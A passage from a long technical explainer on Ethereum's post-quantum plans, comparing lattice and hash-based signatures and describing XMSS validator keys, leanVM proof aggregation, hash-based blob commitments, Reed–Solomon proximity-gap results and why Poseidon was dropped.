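| ML-DSA-44 | Structured lattice | 2,420 | 1,312 |
| XMSS, validator design | Hash | 3,112 | 52 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash | 7,856 | 32 |

A Falcon signature is about ten times as long as an ECDSA signature, and the smallest SLH-DSA signature is about 120 times as long. Each transaction from an ordinary account carries its own signature, so longer signatures would affect fees and block space. Falcon signing also normally uses floating-point arithmetic, which is difficult to implement safely and consistently on different machines.

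SLH-DSA signatures are so large partly because NIST designed the scheme to let each key sign far more times than any wallet would. *SPHINCS minus*, a proposal on Ethereum's research forum, explores versions with a lower limit and with Keccak-256 as the hash function. These versions would not comply with NIST's standard, but they could narrow the size gap.

For validators, however, even Falcon signatures would be too large to send one by one. *Aerie* (Faridi, 2026) puts the number of validator votes at roughly 32,000 per 12-second slot. At that rate, XMSS signatures would take up about 100 million bytes per slot and Falcon signatures about 21 million, whereas a merged BLS signature takes 96 bytes. A post-quantum Ethereum needs a new way to combine votes with either scheme. *The Real Blocker for Post-Quantum Ethereum Isn't the Math*, a February 2026 forum paper, identifies this aggregation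 as the obstacle.

Lattices may make that step easier. The research arm of a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies, has released Aerie, which combines Falcon signatures. Faridi reports that it would be fast enough for a network of Ethereum's size. The firm's researchers have also worked on a lattice-based version of Jolt, their system for producing SNARKs.

The structure that worries Ethereum's researchers also makes lattices versatile. Nearly correct equations remain nearly correct when added, so cryptographers can use them to build encryption and even systems that compute on encrypted data. No one knows how to build practical public-key encryption from hash functions alone. This limitation matters less in Ethereum than elsewhere because validators and account owners mainly need signatures. The forum paper on aggregation warns against confusing encryption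 with signing, since ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a shared secret but cannot sign a transaction.

Lattice-based cryptography is also further along in deployment. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and that Signal and Apple's iMessage use it in their post-quantum designs. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* treats this as a reason to trust the same mathematics in proofs. A weakness in a widely used scheme would attract attention quickly, and other large organisations would share the work of finding a replacement.

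That experience is mostly with encryption, though. Ryan had seen ML-DSA and Falcon less often in deployed protocols, partly because organisations were in more of a hurry to protect encrypted data from later decryption. Hash-based signatures also have an American standard, but the validator design differs from it, so Ethereum would get only part of the benefit of the standard's testing and review.

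### The October debate

In October 2026, a16z crypto publicly criticised Ethereum's plan. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum's Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan* (2026), the firm accepted that hashes are a conservative choice but objected to relying on them exclusively. The plan for combining signatures depends on recursive SNARKs, in which one proof verifies other proofs, and the firm said this could add complexity and new security risks.

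Eli Ben-Sasson, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Zcash, replied that the mathematical structure of lattices could become an attractive target for increasingly capable AI systems. Gabriel Shapiro, general counsel of the blockchain company Delphi Labs, considered the hash-based plan the most practical for the network. However, Shapiro thought accounts and wallets could eventually support lattice signatures if these proved secure against AI-assisted attacks.

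Buterin backed Shapiro and pointed to EIP-8288, a proposed change to Ethereum. Users would sign with a scheme of their choice, and their devices would turn the signature into a STARK, a type of proof that relies on hash functions. The network would check the combined proofs without processing each original signature, so developers would no longer need to add a built-in operation to Ethereum for every new signature scheme. Ben-Sasson agreed this was the right direction.

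Under such a system, an attacker who broke the lattice scheme could still empty the accounts that used lattice signatures, but the break would not let them forge proofs for everyone else. This makes the compromise more attractive than using lattices for validators, where one broken scheme could put the whole network's voting at risk. EIP-8288 would give users who chose lattices more freedom, but it does not answer a16z crypto's objection, because the network would still depend on the machinery for combining proofs that the firm criticised.

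Both sides had commercial reasons for their views on which risk matters more. The firm develops lattice-based tools, and Ben-Sasson co-founded StarkWare, which builds its products on STARKs. Their arguments do not depend on these interests.

Early in 2026 the Ethereum Foundation was already building hash-based signatures for validators and evaluating both lattice and hash-based schemes for accounts. Its preference was therefore not a reaction to the lattice research that Anthropic published at the end of November.

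### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026, six days after the Keccak recommendation, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. Its researchers had produced the results with unreleased Claude models and shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. One paper described a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. The other three strengthened confidence in unstructured lattices, as Otto reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026).

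The quantum result is asymptotic, meaning it describes how the computation needed for an attack grows as the lattice becomes very large. Cryptographers had believed that it grew exponentially with the size, n, of the repeating blocks. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives the new amount of computation as n raised to a multiple of log n when the number of blocks is fixed. This quasi-polynomial growth is far slower than exponential growth. CIRG is a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry.

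An attack whose step count grows more slowly can still take more steps at the sizes people use. In an example with invented numbers, an old attack takes 2^(n/10) steps and a new one takes 2^(10 × L²), where L is the base-2 logarithm of n. At n = 1,024, the old attack takes about 2^102 steps and the new one takes 2^1000. The new attack takes fewer steps only when n passes about 21,000. At n = 1,048,576, it takes 2^4000 steps, while the old one takes more than 2^100,000.

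ML-KEM and ML-DSA use blocks of size 256, and Falcon uses 512 or 1,024. Ryan notes that these are all much smaller than the sizes at which the new result would help an attacker. Larger blocks would favour the new algorithm, but the more secure versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA use more blocks of size 256 instead.

CIRG estimated that 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a scale it called "galactic". Previously known attacks would take vastly less computation but are still far beyond practical reach. The estimate is consistent with the confidence in its standards that NIST (2026) expressed three days later.

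Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, was harsher about the theory. Before the papers were public, he concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that some of the main "post-quantum" schemes were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". The disagreement is partly about words. In theory, a problem no longer counts as hard for quantum computers once the computation needed to solve it grows this slowly, while CIRG and NIST were judging the particular sizes in use. Aaronson also saw no imminent danger, since the attack needs a quantum computer and an enormous amount of computation. But he expected the attack to become more efficient, and CIRG also thought it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future. CIRG considered the key open question to be whether those improvements would ever reduce the resources needed for a real attack.

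Aaronson had asked about this risk when NIST was choosing its schemes. He wondered why designers would not accept larger keys in return for a less structured lattice problem, and says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. The new papers support that preference because the quantum algorithm exploits the algebraic structure that keeps keys small, and Anthropic reported no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considered this, together with the new theoretical results, meaningful evidence for unstructured systems.

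Anthropic became somewhat less confident in the long-term security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though it still ranked them among "the strongest public key algorithms available". It found no better attack for ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes of either kind. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and follow from an OpenAI result in complexity theory. It says the attacks' running time grows only slightly slower than exponentially, and it reports no effect on schemes in use.

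For Ethereum, the main consequence is that the best argument for lattices, their compact signatures, is now harder to separate from the main worry about them, their structure. Falcon and ML-DSA rely on structured lattices to keep signatures small. Unstructured lattices would address the concern that Anthropic's algorithm raises, but would give up much of the saving in size. EconoTimes' *a16z Urges Broader Post-Quantum Defenses After Anthropic Presents Algorithm* (2026) reports that the algorithm also targets Module-SIS, a sister problem of Module-LWE. The lattice version of Jolt relies on Module-SIS. a16z said the algorithm posed no operational threat and called for broader cryptographic defences.

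The papers concern lattices and do not test hash functions, so they do not show that hashes are safer by the same amount. CIRG asked AI companies to report which systems they had tried to attack, how much effort they had spent and which had resisted. Such a report on Keccak would be better evidence of its security than the absence of announced attacks.

### Combining schemes and keeping them replaceable

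CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. Waiting would leave them dependent on older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack requires. Those adopting NIST's current standards should use the highest security level that each application can support. At ML-DSA's highest level, a signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 3,112 bytes in the XMSS design for validators.

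The group also encouraged hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. In a hybrid signature, the owner signs the same message with two schemes, and the software accepts it only if both signatures are valid, so an attacker has to forge both. An account that used ECDSA and Falcon-512 together would need 731 bytes of signatures per transaction. It would stay secure if a quantum computer broke ECDSA, or if someone found a weakness in Falcon before such a computer existed. With SLH-DSA instead of Falcon, the signatures would take 7,921 bytes.

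Hybrids protect against a failure only if the two schemes do not share it. Pairing a hash-based signature with ML-DSA would guard against a lattice breakthrough, but if the hash-based half used Keccak-256, a flaw in Keccak could affect both. Two hash-based signatures built on unrelated hash functions would help more against such a flaw, but they would take up more space and, for validators, require more work to prove.

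CIRG also advised designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly. Ethereum's researchers had planned for this before the November papers. The Ethereum Foundation listed choosing a scheme "later weakened by cryptanalysis" as one risk of committing too early. It prefers to let each account change how it checks signatures without a network-wide upgrade. EIP-8141, another proposal that Buterin discussed, would build this ability into Ethereum.

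Validators have less freedom, because every node must be able to check and combine their votes in the same way. The Foundation's team wants the validators' scheme to change far less often, and only when clearly necessary. While the choice of hash function was still open, Coratger and colleagues suggested that each validator could register keys for two or three hash functions in advance. The registered keys would take up 104 or 156 bytes instead of 52, and the network could switch functions in an emergency without validators having to generate new keys. The aggregation software would still have to support the replacement function, so registering spare keys would remove only one of the delays.

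## How a hash function can secure validators, accounts and data

A hash-based signature works because the hash function is infeasible to reverse. The signer hashes secret values many times to make a public key, and signs a message by revealing intermediate hashes.

### From one secret to a signature

The basic component is a hash chain. A signer picks a random 32-byte secret and applies the hash function 15 times, each time to the previous result. The last result is the public key. To sign the number 9, the signer publishes the ninth result. A verifier hashes it six more times and checks that the outcome matches the public key. A forger who had only the public key would have to run the function backwards.

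To sign a real message, the signer hashes it to a 256-bit digest and cuts the digest into 64 pieces of four bits. Each piece is a number from 0 to 15 and has its own chain, with its own secret.

These 64 chains alone don't prevent forgery. Anyone who sees the value for 9 can hash it once to get the value for 10, so a forger could sign any digest whose numbers were all at least as high as the originals. To prevent this, the signer adds up the steps left in every chain and also signs the total, called a checksum. The total can't exceed 64 × 15 = 960, so it fits into three four-bit numbers, which need three more chains.

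Suppose the 64 numbers add up to 480. The checksum is the total of the remaining steps, which is also 480, or 1, 14, 0 in base 16. If a forger raises one of the numbers by 1, the checksum drops to 479, or 1, 13, 15. The forger then needs the value for 13 in a chain where the signer revealed only the value for 14, and would have to reverse the hash function to get it.

The full signature has 67 values of 32 bytes, or 2,144 bytes, and checking this example takes 510 hashes. Longer chains would make the signature smaller but slower to check. With 8-bit pieces, the signature would need only 34 values, or 1,088 bytes, but a typical check would take more than 4,000 hashes.

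leanXMSS, the version planned for Ethereum's validators, uses a fixed total instead of a checksum. In the working parameters that Coratger and colleagues list, each message becomes 46 numbers from 0 to 7, which must add up to exactly 200. A forger who raises one number has to lower another, which again means reversing the hash. If the numbers do not add up to 200, the signer mixes a new random value into the message and tries again. This takes about 900 attempts on average, because random numbers in this range usually add up to around 161. The extra work for the signer saves work for everyone else. A total of 200 leaves 122 hashes for the verifier, compared with 161 at the average total.

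### Many one-time keys under one tree

Each set of chains can safely sign only one message. Suppose a signer has four short chains whose numbers must add up to 9, and uses them to sign 2, 3, 3, 1 and later, by mistake, 3, 1, 2, 3. An observer can then start from the lower of the two revealed values in each chain (2, 1, 2, 1) and hash forwards to sign 3, 2, 3, 1, which would be impossible with either signature alone.

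A validator votes more than 80,000 times a year, so it needs many one-time keys, but nodes cannot store them all. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, solves this. With eight one-time keys, for example, the signer hashes each public key to make eight leaves, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs to get four values, then two, then a single root. This root serves as the public key for all eight. A signature that uses the fifth key includes the neighbouring hash at each of the three levels, so a verifier can recompute the root and confirm that the key belongs to the tree. This construction is called XMSS (eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme).

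The planned validator tree has 2^32 leaves, or about 4.3 billion. Each leaf's path to the root includes 32 neighbouring hashes, which take up 1,024 bytes. The 52-byte public key consists of the 32-byte root and a 20-byte random value that goes into every hash. Because that value differs between validators, an attacker can't test one guess against all of them at once.

The proposal's signature size of 3,112 bytes assumes 64 chains. With the 46 chains in the working parameters, the same calculation gives 2,536 bytes, and the designers may still change the encoding. The parameters aim for roughly 128 bits of security against ordinary computers and 64 against quantum computers. Sixty-four bits of security is harder to break with quantum computers than with ordinary ones, because quantum steps are slower and a quantum search gains much less from sharing the work among many machines.

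A validator's software derives the secrets for all 4.3 billion keys from one 32-byte seed, so it doesn't have to store the keys. The owner must protect and back up the seed. Building the tree takes hours on a modern multi-core computer. The software then keeps the top half of the tree and two small lower trees in a file of some tens of megabytes, which contains no secrets.

Validators can easily track which leaves they have used because Ethereum already runs on a fixed schedule. Each leaf belongs to one 12-second slot, so the tree would last about 1,600 years, and a validator votes only once in every 32 slots. The slot number determines which leaf to use, so a validator restored from an old backup does not start again on used leaves. A leaf would still be reused if two computers with the same key signed different votes for the same slot. Ethereum already penalises this by taking part of the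 validator's deposit, and with XMSS it would also let an attacker forge signatures for that leaf.

A thief who copies the seed could keep using the key for centuries. One commenter on the proposal therefore asked for an explicit way to cancel a key before its leaves run out.

### Proving that thousands of signatures are valid

Coratger and colleagues calculate that if a million validators all voted in the same slot, their signatures would take up more than 3 GiB. Even the roughly 100 MB of signatures in a normal slot would be far too much to send across the network every 12 seconds. *Post Quantum Signature Aggregation*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, also describes it as infeasible for nodes to check thousands of XMSS signatures individually for every block.

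BLS avoids both problems by adding signatures together, but the Ethereum Foundation knows of no post-quantum scheme with the same property. The Foundation's alternative is to have a computer called an aggregator collect the signatures, check them inside leanVM and publish a proof that the checks succeeded. Other nodes verify the proof and don't need the signatures.

The program's public inputs are the message, the validators' public keys and a string of bits that marks who signed. Its private inputs are the signatures, which the aggregator can discard afterwards. The program outputs a proof that a valid signature exists for every validator marked in the string. The string must be sent with the proof because Ethereum rewards and penalizes validators individually.

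To make the proof, leanVM records each step of the computation in a large table. Fixed rules link the entries. For example, a row that hashes a value must contain the correct output. The software extends the table with an error-correcting code and publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the result. It then answers checks at random positions. If one signature were invalid, some entry in the table would have to violate a rule. The code spreads that fault widely enough for a few hundred checks to find it with overwhelming probability.

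According to leanEthereum's *leanVM*, the project's code repository, an Apple M4 Max can process 1,319 XMSS signatures a second and produce a proof of 338 KiB. At that speed, one computer would need about 24 seconds to process the 32,000 votes in a 12-second slot, so several aggregators would each take a group of validators. leanVM can then run its own verifier on two proofs and produce one proof that covers both, which Coratger and colleagues say takes less than a second. The combined proof stays at roughly 128 to 350 KiB, depending on the settings, and can replace 100 megabytes of signatures.

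Almost all the work is hashing. Each signature needs 122 hashes for its chains and 32 for its tree path, plus some to encode the message and join the chain ends. At 32,000 votes per slot, that is about five million hashes. An ordinary computer can calculate them quickly, but proving that they were calculated correctly takes far more work. If each hash took ten times as long to prove, the same processor would handle only about 130 signatures a second.

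This explains many choices in the signature design, including the short chains and the high fixed total. Both reduce the number of hashes in the proof but make more work for the signer or lengthen the signature. It also affects the choice of hash function. The leanVM benchmarks used Poseidon, which takes little computation to prove, so they do not show how a Keccak-256 version would perform. However, COIN360 reports a July 2026 prototype that proved about 30,000 runs of Keccak's scrambling step per second on one processor core.

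leanVM itself is deliberately small. In Zero Knowledge's *lean Ethereum Part 4* (2026), a podcast episode, two of its developers describe a machine with four basic instructions and two built-in operations. They kept it small partly to make formal verification easier. Coratger and colleagues leave open who would pay aggregators for the computation.

### Signatures for accounts

XMSS would be a poor fit for ordinary accounts because their owners don't sign on a schedule. Someone might send three transactions in a minute and then none for a year, or restore the same wallet on a phone and a laptop that don't share a record of which keys have been used. Accounts therefore need a stateless scheme, in which the signer doesn't have to keep track of past signatures.

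In the SPHINCS family of schemes, the signer hashes the message with a random value to select one of millions of keys at the bottom of a stack of trees. Two messages will occasionally be assigned the same key, so each key is designed to sign a few messages safely.

C13, one of the variants in *SPHINCS minus*, shows how these few-time keys work. The digest supplies eight numbers from 0 to 65,535. Each of the first seven selects one secret from its own tree of 65,536, and the signature reveals those seven secrets with their tree paths. The signer keeps changing the random value until the eighth number is zero, so the signature can leave out an eighth tree. A forger needs another digest that selects the same seven secrets and has zero as its eighth number, and the chance that any one digest does so is 1 in 2^128. If the owner signs a second message with the same key, the forger can use either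 of two secrets in each of the seven trees, and the chance rises to about 1 in 2^121. Security declines gradually with reuse, whereas a one-time key can fail after its second signature.

C13 has about 16.8 million of these keys. Building one tree over all of them for each signature would take too long, so C13 uses two layers of smaller trees. A one-time key in the upper tree signs the root of the lower tree, and the signer builds only two trees of 4,096 leaves each per signature.

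*SPHINCS minus* compares several versions. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, and a plain transfer of ether has traditionally used 21,000 gas.

| Version | Hash function | Signature (bytes) | Hashes to sign | Gas to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C13 | Keccak-256 | 3,704 | 4.3 million | 127,000 |
| C12 | Keccak-256 | 6,512 | 36,600 | 276,000 |
| SLH-DSA-128-24 | SHA-256 | 3,856 | 1.07 billion | 142,000 |
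| SLH-DSA-128-24, modified | Keccak-256 | 3,856 | 1.07 billion | 94,000 |

The signing figures include generating the key from scratch. The gas figures cover only checking the signature. Publishing it costs the owner another 16 gas per byte in the post's cost model, or about 59,000 gas for C13.

The last two rows show signatures with the same structure and size but different hash functions. Verification costs about a third less with Keccak-256 because smart contracts have a cheap built-in instruction for it. This saving is available now, since a wallet that runs as a smart contract could check these signatures without any change to Ethereum.

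Signing is harder. C12 takes 47.5 seconds on the security chip of a Ledger Nano S+, a small device that stores keys offline. C11, another variant designed for such devices, takes 390 seconds. C13 is meant for laptops, while the SLH-DSA versions need a powerful laptop or specialised hardware. A companion design is supposed to cut signing on security chips to about three seconds.

These Keccak versions also limit each key to between 2^14 and 2^20 signatures, depending on the version, while standard SLH-DSA allows up to 2^64. Even the lowest limit, 16,384 signatures, would last about 38 years at 431 transactions a year, a rate that only one active address in a thousand exceeds. An exchange's wallet or an automated trading account could reach it much sooner and would need a larger limit or regular key changes.

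Ethereum's researchers would eventually like to combine account signatures as well. In January 2026, The Quantum Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Elevates Post-Quantum Security to Top Strategic Priority* reported that the Foundation was exploring leanVM for this purpose. Under a draft change that *SPHINCS minus* describes, block builders would fold the signatures into one proof, and each transaction would use about 3,000 gas for verification instead of more than 90,000. However, the post assumes that the signatures use a hash function that takes little computation to prove. According to the post, proving Keccak takes orders of magnitude more, so an owner's device would first have to turn a Keccak-based signature into a proof itself. Faster methods of proving Keccak would reduce that work, but until wallets can use them, Keccak-256 is better suited to signatures that Ethereum checks one by one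 than to those it combines.

### Commitments for blobs

Nodes check that blob data is available by downloading small random samples of it. This works because the builder, the computer that assembles the block, first extends the data with a Reed-Solomon code. The code treats the data as points on a curve and adds more points from the same curve. For instance, the numbers 3 and 5 lie on a straight line that continues through 7 and 9. The builder publishes all four, and any two are enough to recover the line and therefore the original data.

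A dishonest builder might publish 3, 5, 7 and 10 instead. Different pairs would then give different lines, so nodes that used different samples would recover different data. A KZG commitment rules this out because it can only represent a valid curve, but anyone can build a Merkle tree over any list of numbers. A hash-based replacement therefore needs both a tree and a proof that its contents are valid.

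Meng, Wagner and colleagues, in *LeanDA*, have built and measured such a system:

1. The builder extends each blob to twice its length, places the results in rows and cuts each row into cells.
2. It hashes every cell and joins the hashes in Merkle trees, which end in one root.
3. It hashes the root to get a random-looking list of multipliers, one for each position in a row. Multiplying a valid row by this list and adding up the results always gives zero. An invalid row that the builder fixed beforehand has only a negligible chance of doing so.
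4. It uses leanVM to prove that every row passes this test and that the root covers those same rows.
5. Other nodes check the proof, download a few random columns of cells and use the tree paths to confirm that they belong under the root.

The researchers also considered FRIDA and ZODA, two other post-quantum designs, but rejected them because nodes could not put recovered data back into the network in a form that others could verify. KZG already allows this, and the surrounding protocol relies on it.

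On a desktop computer with an Intel i9 processor, leanVM proved about 0.9 MiB of data a second. The largest test in the main comparison had 14 rows of about 620 KiB each, or roughly 8.5 MiB. Proving took nearly 10 seconds, and the full path from builder to accepting node took about 14 seconds, which is longer than a slot. With half as much data, the full path took between seven and eight seconds. These totals exclude delays in passing data between nodes, so real times would be longer. A faster server handled about 28% more data a second over the full path. Like leanVM's signature benchmarks, the tests used Poseidon, and hashing was one of the two parts that required the most computation.

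A researcher then wrote a security proof for the design and, with extensive help from AI, translated it into Lean, a proof-checking language. *Formally Verified Security for PQ-DAS / leanDA* shows that a builder can't open the commitment in two conflicting ways or commit to an invalid row if the Merkle tree and the proof system are secure. The proof covers an abstract version of the scheme and leaves out leanVM's internals, the hash function and any software that Ethereum would run.

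An invalid row has about a 1 in 2^136 chance of passing with randomly chosen multipliers, but the proof has to allow for a builder who tries many roots until one gives favourable multipliers. After 2^64 attempts, it guarantees only that the chance of success is below about 1 in 2^36. No known attack comes close to this limit. The researcher suspects that the proof method causes some of this weakening of the guarantee, and notes that testing each row with two lists of multipliers, or using larger numbers, would reduce the part due to the row test.

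### What the proofs assume beyond the hash

The multipliers in the blob design and the random checks in leanVM both come from a hash. If the prover could choose which positions to open, it could avoid the faulty ones. Hashing the commitment determines the positions, and the prover can change them only by starting again with a new commitment. To show that this is secure, cryptographers usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, an ideal function whose outputs are random and independent.

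The assumption that the hash function behaves like an ideal random function is stronger than collision resistance, and no real function satisfies it exactly. The XMSS design can do without it, but some of the designers have considered using it because the proof system needs it anyway and it would let a signature fit in one internet packet. When leanVM verifies its own earlier proofs, it has to run the hash function as a program. An ideal random function has no program, so the usual security proofs don't fully cover this step.

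leanVM also depends on a question about error-correcting codes. It extends its table of steps with a Reed-Solomon code, and a protocol called WHIR tests whether the committed values are close to a valid codeword, meaning a list of values that the code could have produced. WHIR reads only a small part of the list. If the list differs from every codeword in 30% of its positions, one random check misses all the differences 70% of the time, so the verifier repeats the check until a miss is extremely unlikely.

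Testing every column of the table separately would take too long, so WHIR combines columns using random multipliers and tests the combination. This is safe only if faulty columns rarely combine into something that looks valid. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) describes the property designers need: if enough random combinations of two lists are close to the code, then both lists are close to it. WHIR relies on a stronger form, which also requires the two lists to match codewords in the same positions as the combination does.

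The size of the proof depends on how "close" is defined. For a code that doubles the length of the data, mathematicians have long had a proof that works up to a distance of about 29%, called the Johnson radius. The theoretical maximum is 50%, called capacity. At the Johnson radius, each check adds half a bit of security, so 100 bits take about 200 checks. Near capacity, each check adds almost a full bit, so about 100 checks are enough.

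This calculation is rough because WHIR runs in several stages, but it matches leanVM's measurements well. The 338 KiB proof relies only on proven results. leanEthereum also lists a 176 KiB proof that relies on a more optimistic conjecture about distance, with little change in speed. Coratger and colleagues put the provable security at 123 bits, so the larger proofs remain secure even if the conjecture is wrong.

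The Ethereum Foundation offered the $1 million Proximity Prize to settle how far beyond the Johnson radius designers can safely go. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) set out the questions. By then, the most optimistic answer, that the property holds all the way to capacity, had already failed. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved several conjectures of this kind, including the one made for WHIR. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) gives a simple counterexample for the type of code that many proof systems use.

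In autumn 2026, mathematicians using AI proved most of what the designers hoped for. Brakensiek, Chen, Putterman, Zhang and Zheng found an efficient way to list all the codewords near a damaged one at distances almost up to capacity. Jeronimo (2026), in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, extended their technique to the property that WHIR needs. Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026), in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*, credit the prize with starting the large public effort that led to both results.

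The new theorem is consistent with the counterexamples. It applies at any fixed distance below capacity, such as 49% or 49.9%, once the codewords are long enough. The counterexample of Krachun and colleagues approaches 50% as the codewords grow, so it eventually passes any fixed distance below 50%.

leanVM can't yet adopt the smaller proofs on the strength of this theorem. Jeronimo shows that the chance of an unlucky combination is at most n^C/q, where n is the length of the codeword, q is the number of values that a multiplier can take, and C depends on how close to capacity the designer wants to go. In leanVM, q is about 2^155. If a codeword has 2^20 entries, about a million, then C = 2 would give a bound of 1 in 2^115, already short of the current 123 bits. With C = 8 the bound would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. Jeronimo gives no practical values for C and leaves open the largest safe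 distance, which was part of the prize question.

Harsha and colleagues also limit the theorem to number systems of large characteristic, in which 1 has to be added to itself many times before the total wraps around to 0. leanVM's current system qualifies because this takes about two billion additions. Binary fields, in which 1 + 1 = 0, do not qualify. They suit functions such as Keccak, which work on individual bits, and some newer methods for proving standard hashes use them. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) cites counterexamples beyond the Johnson radius over binary fields. If Ethereum's developers switched to such a field to prove Keccak faster, they might have to keep the larger proofs.

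## Why Poseidon was the first choice and was dropped

The leanVM benchmarks used Poseidon because ordinary hash functions had long been too slow to prove. The Ethereum Foundation spent almost two years paying researchers to attack Poseidon, and nobody reported a break of the full function with its recommended settings. The Foundation dropped Poseidon in August 2026 mainly because new proof systems could prove ordinary hash functions fast enough.

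### The cost of proving single bits

Many SNARKs do all their arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. The prover expresses a computation as a list of equations called constraints, each of which can include at most one multiplication of unknown values. In the most common type of SNARK around 2020, proving time grew in proportion to the number of constraints.

SHA-256 and Keccak work on single bits. One of their basic steps is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. An ordinary processor can XOR 64 pairs of bits in one instruction. A SNARK that works modulo a prime has to treat each bit as a separate number and calculate a + b − 2ab for each pair of bits a and b, so 64 pairs take 64 multiplications. It also needs a constraint on each input bit to ensure that it is 0 or 1, because a dishonest prover could otherwise use another number.

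One run of SHA-256's scrambling function can take tens of thousands of constraints this way, according to the security consultant Marin Ivezic (2026) in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*. This slowed proofs in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses SNARKs to hide the details of payments. In his 2018 Ethereum conference talk, *New hash functions for Ethereum, SNARKs, and STARKs*, Khovratovich said that Zcash's proofs originally took more than 40 seconds to make, and he called for new hash functions designed for proofs.

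### A hash made of powers

Dmitry Khovratovich and four other cryptographers published Poseidon the following year. It works directly on the numbers the SNARK uses. Each round adds a fixed constant to every number, raises numbers to a small power, then replaces each number with a weighted sum of them all. The table of weights is called a matrix.

In a toy version with the prime 17, a round of the function might start with 2 and 5. Adding the constants 1 and 3 gives 3 and 8, whose cubes, 27 and 512, leave remainders of 10 and 2 when divided by 17. The round then combines these remainders into two new numbers. Twice the first plus the second is 22, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the first plus twice the second is 14. Only the cubes need their own constraints, because the SNARK can fold additions and multiplications by fixed numbers into other equations.

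Poseidon saves more work by using two kinds of round. The full rounds at the beginning and end raise every number to a fixed power, while the partial rounds in the middle raise only one. A standard version works on three numbers and has 8 full and 57 partial rounds, so it computes 81 powers. Each is a fifth power and takes three multiplications (for x², x⁴ and x⁵), so the whole function needs 243 constraints.

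In *Poseidon* (2021), Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues compared their hash with two others intended for SNARKs. Zcash's designers introduced the Pedersen hash, which uses elliptic curves. Rescue resembles Poseidon but has no partial rounds.

| Hash function | Bits hashed per run | Constraints | Constraints per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon, three numbers | 510 | 243 | 0.47 |
| Poseidon, five numbers | 1,020 | 300 | 0.29 |
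| Rescue, three numbers | 510 | 268 | 0.52 |
| Pedersen hash | 516 | 869 | 1.68 |

Rescue needed almost as few constraints as Poseidon, but Poseidon was about 16 times faster on an ordinary processor. With Poseidon, a user could prove in less than a second that they belonged to a group of a billion, without revealing which member they were. Many rollups and proof systems adopted it.

Poseidon's designers also made a sister function, Starkad, for binary fields, a type of field that later helped make Poseidon unnecessary. They abandoned Starkad because it was less secure than Poseidon and not especially useful for the proof systems of the time.

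Poseidon's simple formulas were a concern from the start because they also give an attacker equations to work with. A post on Ethereum's research forum, *Arithmetic hash based alternatives to KZG for proto-danksharding (EIP-4844)*, considered Poseidon for blob commitments but called its reliance on so much algebraic structure "relatively untested". In November 2021, the Foundation offered $200,000 in bounties for attacks on weakened versions of Poseidon and similar hashes.

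### How much of the 2025 design depended on it

Justin Drake published the lean Ethereum proposal on 31 July 2025. It would make one hash function the basis of validator signatures, blob commitments and proofs that nodes had executed transactions correctly. The more detailed lean consensus plan followed in November. It based leanVM on Poseidon2, a faster version of Poseidon that three of the original five designers had announced in 2023.

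leanVM does its arithmetic modulo a prime called KoalaBear, 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, or 2,130,706,433. According to Fractalyze's *Lean VM*, the designers chose it because Poseidon needs fewer rounds there and can use an efficient power. That power is the cube, which takes two multiplications instead of three. The machine also had two built-in operations, POSEIDON_16 and POSEIDON_24, which ran Poseidon2 on 16 or 24 numbers at once. Without them, leanVM would have had to run each hash as a long program of separate additions and multiplications, and prove every step.

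The plan's target was 1,000 signature verifications a second. In January 2026, leanEthereum's *leanMultisig* (since renamed leanVM) reported 554 on an Apple M4 Max. The same computer could prove 560,000 Poseidon2 hashes a second when it proved nothing else. Verifying 554 signatures takes fewer than 90,000 hashes, at about 160 per signature, which suggests that linking the hashes together took much of the prover's time. Further work raised the rate to 1,319 signatures a second by May, above the target.

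Buterin estimated that proving 200,000 hashes a second would be enough for a post-quantum Ethereum. Ivezic calculated that validator signatures alone would need about 374,000. Several aggregators would share this work, so the difference between the two figures matters less than their scale. When the plan was written, provers could not reach either rate with ordinary hashes, but they could with Poseidon. Buterin had noted in *Possible futures of the Ethereum protocol, part 4* (October 2024) that the blockchain company Polygon had proved 1.7 million Poseidon hashes a second on a laptop.

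With the KoalaBear prime, each number holds about 31 bits, so a fingerprint of four numbers has about 124 bits of security, slightly short of the usual goal of 128. A fifth number would have made the signatures longer. To keep each signature within a single internet packet, the designers would then have had to double the length of the hash chains from 8 to 16, as leanEthereum notes.

The hash function would also be hard to change after launch. Wagner points out in *Comparing XMSS Parameters (conservative vs subMTU)* that developers must choose it before validators can register their keys. A serious flaw discovered later could force hundreds of thousands of validators to replace those keys, unless they had already registered spare keys for a different hash function.

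### Paying researchers to attack it

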